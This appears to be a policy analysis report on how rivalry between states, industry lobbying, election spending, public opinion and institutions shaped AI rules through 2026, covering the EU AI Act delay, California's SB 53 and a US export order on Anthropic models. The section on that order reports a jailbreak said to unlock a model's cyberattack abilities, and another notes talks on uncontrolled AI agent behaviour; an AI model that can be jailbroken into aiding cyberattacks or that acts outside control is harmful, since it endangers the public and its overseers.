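Competition between countries has four possible outcomes. Countries may keep separate rules and accept some regulatory arbitrage, or they may agree on common rules because the differences have become too expensive. One large market may set the standard for everyone, which is called the Brussels effect. Or countries may insist on rules so different that companies must build separate products or leave some markets.

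In the model, governments face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If they let companies choose among countries' rules, strict governments lose control. If they close the gaps with strong national rules, companies lose the savings that come from selling one AI model everywhere. Lancieri and colleagues predicted that governments would accept some of that loss through "strategic fragmentation", in which states keep control over what matters most to them, such as computing power and training data, and cooperate where both sides gain.

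They also read President Trump's early AI policy as a move towards the industry's interests that would encourage companies to shift operations to the United States. That was reasonable in 2025, but a year later the same administration forced a leading American developer to withdraw its newest models. This fits the model, in which national interests can prevail over business ones, but nearly any development would fit one of the model's outcomes. The model is therefore more useful for working out who might respond to a rule, and how, than for predicting which rules will appear.

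### Why rivalry can bring controls

In a security contest, a government's main fear is no longer that developers will leave, as it is in a race for investment, but that a rival will steal a model or buy access to it and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research. Light rules then carry an added risk that grows with the model's abilities, which raises c in the game.

American officials were using this language by mid-2026. The administration said it feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries, and CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

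However, security concerns strengthen only some kinds of rules. They give a government reason to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and restrict foreign access. They give it much less reason to stop recruitment software from discriminating against applicants, or to publish test results. A government can also cite the same rival as a reason not to impose domestic rules that might slow its own developers. Rivalry may therefore lead to tighter restrictions on access to AI but looser rules on how companies build it.

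CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) argues that the US federal government has moved from a market-driven approach towards influence over the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, mainly to win a race with China. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project.

### The EU delays part of its AI Act

The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, looks at first like a case of competition loosening rules. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies wrote to the Commission asking for a two-year "clock-stop". They wanted the pause to cover duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness in the AI race, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not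 opening door*. The letter came from a business campaign called the EU AI Champions Initiative, according to Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*.

Six days later, 43 associations asked the Commission not to delay or reopen the Act, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. The Commission rejected a general pause at that stage, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

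Support for a narrower delay grew over the following months. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November, the French and German digital ministers backed postponing the high-risk duties. France's Anne Le Hénanff, citing the lead of the United States and China, said, "We simply cannot afford to hinder our companies' ability to innovate." Her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, preferred to build products first and examine their safety afterwards, according to *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025). The Commission published its proposal the next day.

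The official reason for delaying the high-risk duties was more practical. These duties depend on technical standards that set out how to comply and on national authorities that supervise companies, and both were late. The final regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), states that this lateness had made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry group, called a delay to the duties urgent because the standards would not be ready. Critics of the delay mentioned the problem too. *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Euronews, 2025) quotes one complaint that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities.

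The table compares the original Act, the Commission's proposal and the final law.

| Subject | Original AI Act | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Six months after standards or other tools are ready; December 2027 at the latest | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2027 | Twelve months after standards or other tools are ready; August 2028 at the latest | August 2028 |
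| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale | August 2026 | February 2027 | December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it | Commission and governments promote it | Companies must support it |
| Tools that make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Ban from December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | No delay | No delay |

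The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Act's first high-risk duties would have applied, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It also gave the AI Office more power over products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) concludes that the amendments neither suspend the Act nor deregulate AI wholesale.

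Legislators delayed the duties on high-risk systems but not those on general-purpose models, and late standards explain this better than fear of falling behind in AI. Companies with high-risk systems had no finished standards, while developers of general-purpose models could already follow the EU's Code of Practice. If fear of falling behind had been the only cause, we might expect legislators to have paused the general-purpose duties too, because those apply most directly to the companies in the race and the chief executives had asked for a pause.

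A subtler competition argument also fits the pattern. American companies build most of the leading general-purpose models sold in Europe, while many European banks, hospitals and manufacturers use or sell high-risk systems. A government that wanted to help domestic industry might therefore delay the high-risk duties and keep the others. The weakness in this argument is that European companies also build products on general-purpose models, which helps explain why their chief executives wanted a broader pause.

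The Commission's draft would have ended the delay soon after standards became available. The final law fixed the dates instead, so the delay will last until December 2027 even if the standards arrive earlier. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked for exactly those dates. Fixed dates also help companies plan, so this does not show that the official reason for the delay was a pretext. Legislators also did not grant everything CCIA requested. It wanted another six months for marking AI-generated content, but the final law allowed less time than the Commission had proposed.

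Other parts of the package had little to do with missing standards. For example, the Commission wanted to remove companies' duty to train staff in AI. It expected this to save €223 million a year, out of €430 million for all the amendments. Delaying the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million. The €430 million comes to about €1 a year per EU resident, which seems too little to change Europe's position in AI. These are the Commission's own estimates of administrative costs, and it did no separate impact assessment, so the wider effects are uncertain.

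Competition probably made EU governments willing to reopen the AI Act. Their campaign for simpler regulation began in 2024, well before anyone knew how late the AI standards would be, and it also covered farming, chemicals and cars. The missing standards then largely determined which AI duties they postponed.

### The United States blocks its own company's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a restricted group. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure compliance. Greenberg Traurig's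 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Officials said that researchers at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that unlocked the underlying model's full cyberattack abilities. They also accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, had revealed only minor, already known flaws, and gave users nothing they could not get from other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Each side had an obvious interest in its version, and the officials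 spoke anonymously.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls.

A race to the bottom cannot explain this order, because the United States took two of its best models away from paying customers, and from its own citizens, in the middle of a contest with China. Security rivalry explains it better, since the worry was that dangerous abilities would reach foreigners, but it does not fully explain why the order treated British users the same as Chinese ones.

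Some observers suspected another motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against one company or extreme concern for security. He noted that the same administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its products as dangerous.

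The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that its action against Anthropic was not purely personal. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners later in June. But this was a request, not an order, so the two companies were treated differently. Most likely, a security concern prompted the action against Anthropic and poor relations with the company made it harsher.

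The episode also gives companies reason to ask what will happen if they refuse a request under America's voluntary scheme. According to Fox Business, officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case under the June executive order. The Commerce Department then used a different law to impose something close to a licence.

These powers allowed the government to act within days and without a vote in Congress, but they are a poor substitute for general safety rules. The government published no test that other developers could apply to their own models, and its letter to Anthropic gave no details of the concern. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants Congress to define it in a statute with a transparent procedure.

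### China promotes and controls AI together

China's government has promoted AI consistently since a 2017 national plan while keeping strong control over the companies, so its approach is hard to classify as either strict or light. CERRE describes private firms there as effectively subordinate to the state's aims, which have recently broadened from developing AI to spreading it through the economy. Such a government has less reason to fear that its rules will drive companies away.

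China has adjusted its AI rules to protect innovation. The April 2023 draft of its rules on generative AI covered research and development as well as public services, which might have slowed Chinese developers. The final Interim Measures, issued three months later, exempted organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public, and required authorities to give equal weight to development and security. The government kept content controls on services open to the public, where it feared a loss of political control.

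Strict controls can also keep out foreign competitors and leave more of the market to domestic companies. Google left the Chinese search market because it would not comply with censorship, a case Lancieri and colleagues use as an example of market withdrawal. The simple game leaves out this possible benefit to domestic companies, because in it strict rules always drive business away.

### States without frontier developers

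Most governments have no frontier developer to attract or protect, which in the game should make strict rules easier to adopt. If light rules would gain a state only 0.2 instead of 1, strict rules become worthwhile once the expected loss from accidents exceeds 0.2. Australia's plan for a regulator that can penalise foreign developers is consistent with this.

But these states have less influence over the companies. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, and a state with a smaller market would find such a refusal harder to resist. CERRE finds that countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore tend to favour international agreements and voluntary standards, partly because foreign firms hold most of the private power in AI.

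Customers in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 because of the June order, a decision made in Washington in which their governments had no say. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. This is the case for technological sovereignty, the ability to use important technology without depending on a foreign government or company.

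The pursuit of sovereignty can loosen or tighten rules. A government that wants a domestic developer may spare it from costly duties, as Le Hénanff's argument implies. The same government may demand more from foreign developers, such as guaranteed access or local testing. It may also decide that investment matters more than regulation. The investment plans from the Dublin summit suggest that Europe has so far put much of its effort into funding.

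### Can rivals share a concern?

China's President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack became public. He and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' descriptions of the agreement, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI".

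Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had discussed uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Both dangers could harm either country without giving the other an advantage, which makes them easier for rivals to discuss than military uses of AI. In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

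The agreement limits neither country's AI development. The White House did not specify which agencies would run the channel or which incidents would require its use. Trump had repeated his opposition to new restrictions just before the summit. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the agreement may be about as much as the relationship can support.

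The United States and the Soviet Union made a similarly modest agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, to set up a direct line for emergencies. Both continued to build nuclear weapons. Such a line mainly reduces the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, and it can do so while the two sides keep competing.

The AI channel could still lead to new domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about an incident it has not heard of. The United States has no such federal requirement. The White House task force discussed national reporting standards in the same week as Bessent's November remarks, though no evidence yet connects the two.

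## How much do companies and voters shape the rules?

Whether a particular duty survives from one draft of a bill to the next depends largely on who is pressing the legislators, and rivalry between states cannot explain it. AI companies have money, technical knowledge and a strong interest in the bill's details. Voters decide who holds office, but few have an opinion on technical provisions such as compute thresholds.

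### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is industry influence that shifts a rule towards private interests and against the public interest. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often get the regulation they want, such as licences that keep newcomers out. Most people who warn of capture in AI policy use the term in a similar sense.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society) defines regulatory capture more broadly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Both weak rules and a lack of rules can meet this definition.

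They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American, British and EU think tanks. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

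| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research, provide computing power, promote sympathetic academics | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select information about their models | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from policymakers' deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
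| Media capture | Pay for content, co-host events, build ties with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money, hospitality or speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the bodies that write standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda by publishing voluntary safety policies that legislators later use as models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and California now requires large developers to have a similar framework. The company probably influenced the law, but this does not seem to have harmed the public.

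The numbers measure which channels experts noticed, and a widely noticed channel may still have little effect. The sample was small and not random, and showing people a list affects what they mention. The interviews are also old. Only four experts identified donations as important, but a year and a half later AI investors set up one of the largest single-issue election funds in the country.

A company's influence over a rule counts as capture only if it leaves the public worse off. If a company persuades legislators to drop a reporting duty, for example, it may have done so by pointing out a real flaw in the duty.

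People also disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested 14 goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US AI policy.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main frontier AI bills, which makes the state a good place to look for company influence. SB 1047, from 2024, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

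OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. So did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, and several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would harm academic research and open-source software. Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

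He also asked Li and two other academic leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise him on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result. It took no position on any bill, but its eight principles emphasised transparency. It called for companies to disclose more about their safety practices, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It also argued that policymakers could rely on modelling, simulations and historical experience as well as on observed harm. This weakened the common argument that governments should wait to regulate AI until it has demonstrably hurt someone.

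SB 53 began in early 2025 as a narrower bill, mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the main duties on frontier developers in July, a few weeks after the experts' final report.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The experts' eight principles (2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Favour disclosure of safety practices | Required and public |
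| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | Not included | No |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Not included | Not required |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Yearly audit from 2026 | Favour outside evaluation | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Favour a reporting system | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Favour it | Yes |
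| Customer checks by owners of large computing clusters | Required | Not included | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | Not included | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

The politics also changed, with Anthropic endorsing SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Trade associations such as TechNet still opposed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed comparable federal or European arrangements. OpenAI and Meta both cautiously welcomed the law after it was signed. New York's governor later cut back her state's bill to resemble SB 53.

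Industry pressure may explain these changes, since the duties that disappeared were mostly ones the companies had fought. But some academics had also opposed SB 1047, and Newsom had his own objections. His advisers then gave him an alternative, which was hard for him to reject because it came from them.

The experts favoured outside evaluation, so their advice cannot explain why SB 53 lost its requirement for it. Industry pressure is a likelier explanation, since developers would have had to pay for the audits and give outsiders access, but that is only an inference from their interests. Whether the removal was regulatory capture also depends on how much safety the audits would have added, which nobody had tested.

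### What OpenAI and Anthropic supported in 2026

By 2026, leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic both said they wanted regulation, but they supported very different bills. *WIRED* reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, if they had published their safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill because it thought this gave companies too much protection.

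SB 53 and SB 3444 both rely on published safety documents. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish them, and a company that doesn't can face a penalty. Under SB 3444, publishing them would also have protected a company from lawsuits by injured people. A legislator who heard only that "the industry supports transparency" would miss this difference.

The companies also disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and a narrow exemption so that rivals could discuss it. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the companies were already working together on safety and did not need one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

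### Money for lobbyists and elections

Most people who lobby on AI work for industry. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and the total number of AI lobbyists there had risen by 120% in a year. In Brussels, 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry.

The frontier developers' own lobbying budgets are fairly small. OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025, while Anthropic's spending rose from about $0.7 million to about $3 million. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, but that total includes lobbying on many other subjects.

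Election spending is much larger and goes mostly through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated AI-related election spending in 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei and other donors concerned about AI safety |
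| Policy aim | Light federal rules that replace state ones | Stricter rules |
| Money raised | More than $125 million in 2025 | $80 million before the November election |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

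The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the election. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* gives Leading the Future's fundraising for 2025. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* gives Public First's total and reports that half came from Anthropic. Meta also set up its own super PAC, partly to counter state AI laws (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

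Leading the Future had 85% of its candidates elected, compared with 59% for Public First. But it spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. One was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Leading the Future and a related committee spent a total of $4.8 million supporting her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

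Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was Leading the Future's most prominent target. He lost his Democratic primary for a House seat in June, although Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. Either the attacks worked better than the support, or other factors decided the race. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes how the attacks helped Bores early on by drawing attention to him when he was not close to leading. But Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help.

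Leading the Future also lost a donation over the Bores race. OpenAI employees objected strongly to the role of their president, Brockman, and he cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Staff can apparently limit their executives' political activity, at least where skilled staff are hard to replace.

Both networks mostly stayed out of the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. Primaries are cheaper to influence because few people vote and many candidates are unknown. The Intercept also thought the networks pulled back once they saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become.

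Donors who help elect a candidate cannot be sure of that candidate's vote. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

The money may have had more effect on politicians who were never targeted. A legislator who saw $8 million spent to defeat Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision wouldn't show up in election results. Critics accuse Leading the Future of intending this effect, but evidence for it would have to come from legislators who admit to holding back. Opponents of regulation also have an easier task than supporters, because a bill must pass every stage to become law and they need to block it at only one.

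### Why would a company ask for regulation?

Companies that ask for regulation may fear what AI could do. They may also hope that the rules will protect them from competition by burdening smaller rivals more.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, suspects that AI companies want regulation to protect them from competition. On 15 September 2026, days after Amodei's proposal, he said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He did not name Anthropic and said this was his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley incumbents.

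A fixed compliance cost takes up a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. If complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies pay even less if the law requires what they already do. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought some companies supported regulation because it let them avoid new costs while forcing competitors to match their practices.

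However, the laws that Anthropic has supported do not fit this explanation well. SB 53's revenue threshold spares the start-ups that a moat would be meant to keep out, although the full duties could still burden a mid-sized developer just above it. Another interviewee, an economist, doubted that regulation could add much of a barrier to entry when a single training run may cost a billion dollars. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. The experts worried more that companies would get weak rules.

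In August, Ferguson had called competition among developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, no moat protects the leading companies from competitors yet, but falling costs would also give them more reason to want one.

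He objects to new rules that large companies help to write, not to holding developers responsible. Later in September, he argued that developers should be liable for harm done by agents acting on their instructions, and that existing law could often deal with such harm, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*.

Anthropic's political spending is limited evidence that its concern about safety is real. It provided about $40 million, half of Public First's $80 million and many times its own lobbying budget, and the candidates this money supports want rules that would bind Anthropic too. But a company that sells itself as the safe choice also gains if customers and governments value safety. Anthropic's support for a legal power to block unsafe models is stronger evidence, because the US government had just taken Anthropic's newest models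 off the market. Still, the company might prefer a predictable statute to another sudden order.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models, while the company lobbied in Brussels to soften the AI Act. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Private letters and proposed amendments are therefore better evidence of what a company wants than testimony or blog posts.

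The two motives can also work together. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they profited when legal shops closed. Legislators could cite the Baptists' reasons while serving both groups. A single AI company can contain both kinds of supporter, so asking which clauses it wants and whom they would burden is more useful than trying to identify its one true motive.

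### What do people want?

Surveys consistently find that most people want AI regulation. In 2025 the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate.

It is easy to support regulation in general when a survey question mentions no tradeoff. Gallup included one in a 2025 survey of roughly 3,000 US adults. Gold reports that 80% wanted the government to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI capabilities developed more slowly. That is strong support, but the wording encouraged it, because "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist, and data security is popular with people who have no view on frontier models.

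American opinion is also less partisan on AI than on many other subjects. In a Pew Research Center survey from the same year, nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

Opinion was more divided earlier. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The surveys' questions differ, so we cannot calculate a trend, but opinion has probably moved towards concern.

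Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common accusation that talk of human extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. They showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against one supposed form of agenda-setting, although reading a few headlines is a much weaker influence than years of lobbying.

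Legislators respond to stories as well as to expertise. In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed information about AI policy to more than 7,300 US state legislators. Stories and expert information increased legislators' engagement with the material by about the same amount. Clicking a link doesn't show how a legislator will vote, but the result suggests that a vivid incident or personal account can compete with a technical briefing for attention.

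### How much does AI affect votes?

Public support for a rule affects elections only if people care enough about it to change their vote. Political scientists call this level of concern salience. Suppose that 80% of voters support an AI law and 10% oppose it. If 2% of supporters and 20% of opponents would change their vote over the law, backing it could gain a politician 1.6% of all votes and lose them 2%. A small group with a lot at stake can therefore defeat a proposal that most people want.

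Evidence conflicts on how much AI mattered to voters in 2026. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Just before the election, HR NEWS cited polls in which voters did not rank AI highly among the issues that would decide their vote.

Both may be right, because voters can call many issues a major factor but have to choose between them when ranking. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of higher electricity bills or construction near their homes. Someone who votes against a data centre may have no opinion on whether a frontier model needs an outside audit.

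The distinction affects which rules public anger produces. Forty-three cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit. Such restrictions are easy to understand, and local governments can impose them. They might slow AI development by limiting computing power, but they do not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities.

The Democrats' victory in November is weak evidence that voters want AI regulated, although some people treat it as a mandate. Many Democrats campaigned against the technology industry, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe successful candidates in Texas and Ohio who used unease about data centres against Republican opponents. But there was a strong national swing towards Democrats, so many of them would probably have won without mentioning AI. A better test would compare similar districts where Democrats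 did and did not campaign on AI.

Politicians' beliefs about the election may matter more than what caused the result. If members of Congress now think voters will punish them for siding with AI companies, they may support stricter rules even if AI decided few races. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members would fear voters on this issue more than industry spending. He works for a progressive advocacy group, so his prediction partly reflects what he hopes will happen.

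### Do more worried countries have stricter rules?

If public worry were a major reason rules differ, countries with more worried people should generally have stricter rules. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned than excited alongside national or EU rules as of December 2026.

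| Country | More concerned than excited | Binding rules for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | None at federal level; some states have them |
| Italy | 50% | Yes, through the EU |
| Australia | 49% | None; government has promised a bill |
| United Kingdom | 39% | None |
| Germany | 29% | Yes, through the EU |
| Japan | 28% | None; statute has no penalties for companies |
| South Korea | 16% | Yes |

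Countries whose publics worry more about AI do not consistently have stricter rules. Of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, South Korea had the least worried public but has a binding law, while the United States had one of the most worried and has only voluntary federal rules. Italians were far more worried than Germans, but the same EU law covers both. Pew's results did not include China, but in a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, 87% of people there said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. China has nonetheless had binding rules on generative AI since 2023.

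Seven countries are too few to rule out any effect of public opinion, especially since Italy and Germany share one law. Pew's survey is also from early 2025, after the EU and South Korea had passed their laws, so strict rules may have made people there less worried. Surveys from before the laws would avoid that problem.

Public opinion may still affect a country's rules when worry grows or an election makes it politically risky to ignore. For example, Australia's government promised a regulator soon after the public learned of the Medicare breach. But the level of public worry doesn't reliably predict which countries have binding rules.

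## Why do governments under similar pressure write different laws?

Companies, voters and rival states can all push a government towards a rule, but officials still need a legal way to make it. Their options depend on the powers that earlier laws gave them, how many other bodies must agree, and which body has authority over the subject. Similar pressure can therefore lead to different laws in countries with different institutions.

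### How quickly did governments respond to ChatGPT?

ChatGPT makes the comparison easier because it gave every government the same starting date, 30 November 2022.

| Date | Step | Days after ChatGPT | Legal power used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data | 120 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 |
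| 11 April 2023 | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 132 | An agency's power to issue rules under existing internet and data laws |
| 10 July 2023 | China issues the final Interim Measures | 222 | Same |
| 15 August 2023 | The Interim Measures take effect | 258 | Same |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 334 | Presidential authority and the Defense Production Act of 1950 |
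| 8 December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 373 | Ordinary EU lawmaking |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin | 976 | The AI Act |

Morrison Foerster's *China*, a law firm briefing, gives the date of China's draft, and the Library of Congress's *China* (2023) gives the dates of the final rules.

These steps differ in scope and legal force. Italy's order applied to one company and lasted about a month, while the EU's deal in December 2023 was a political agreement on a text that had no legal force yet. If we count the days until developers had duties to follow, the gap between Italy and the EU grows from 253 days to 856. The EU also began working on its law before ChatGPT existed, so the process took longer than 373 days.

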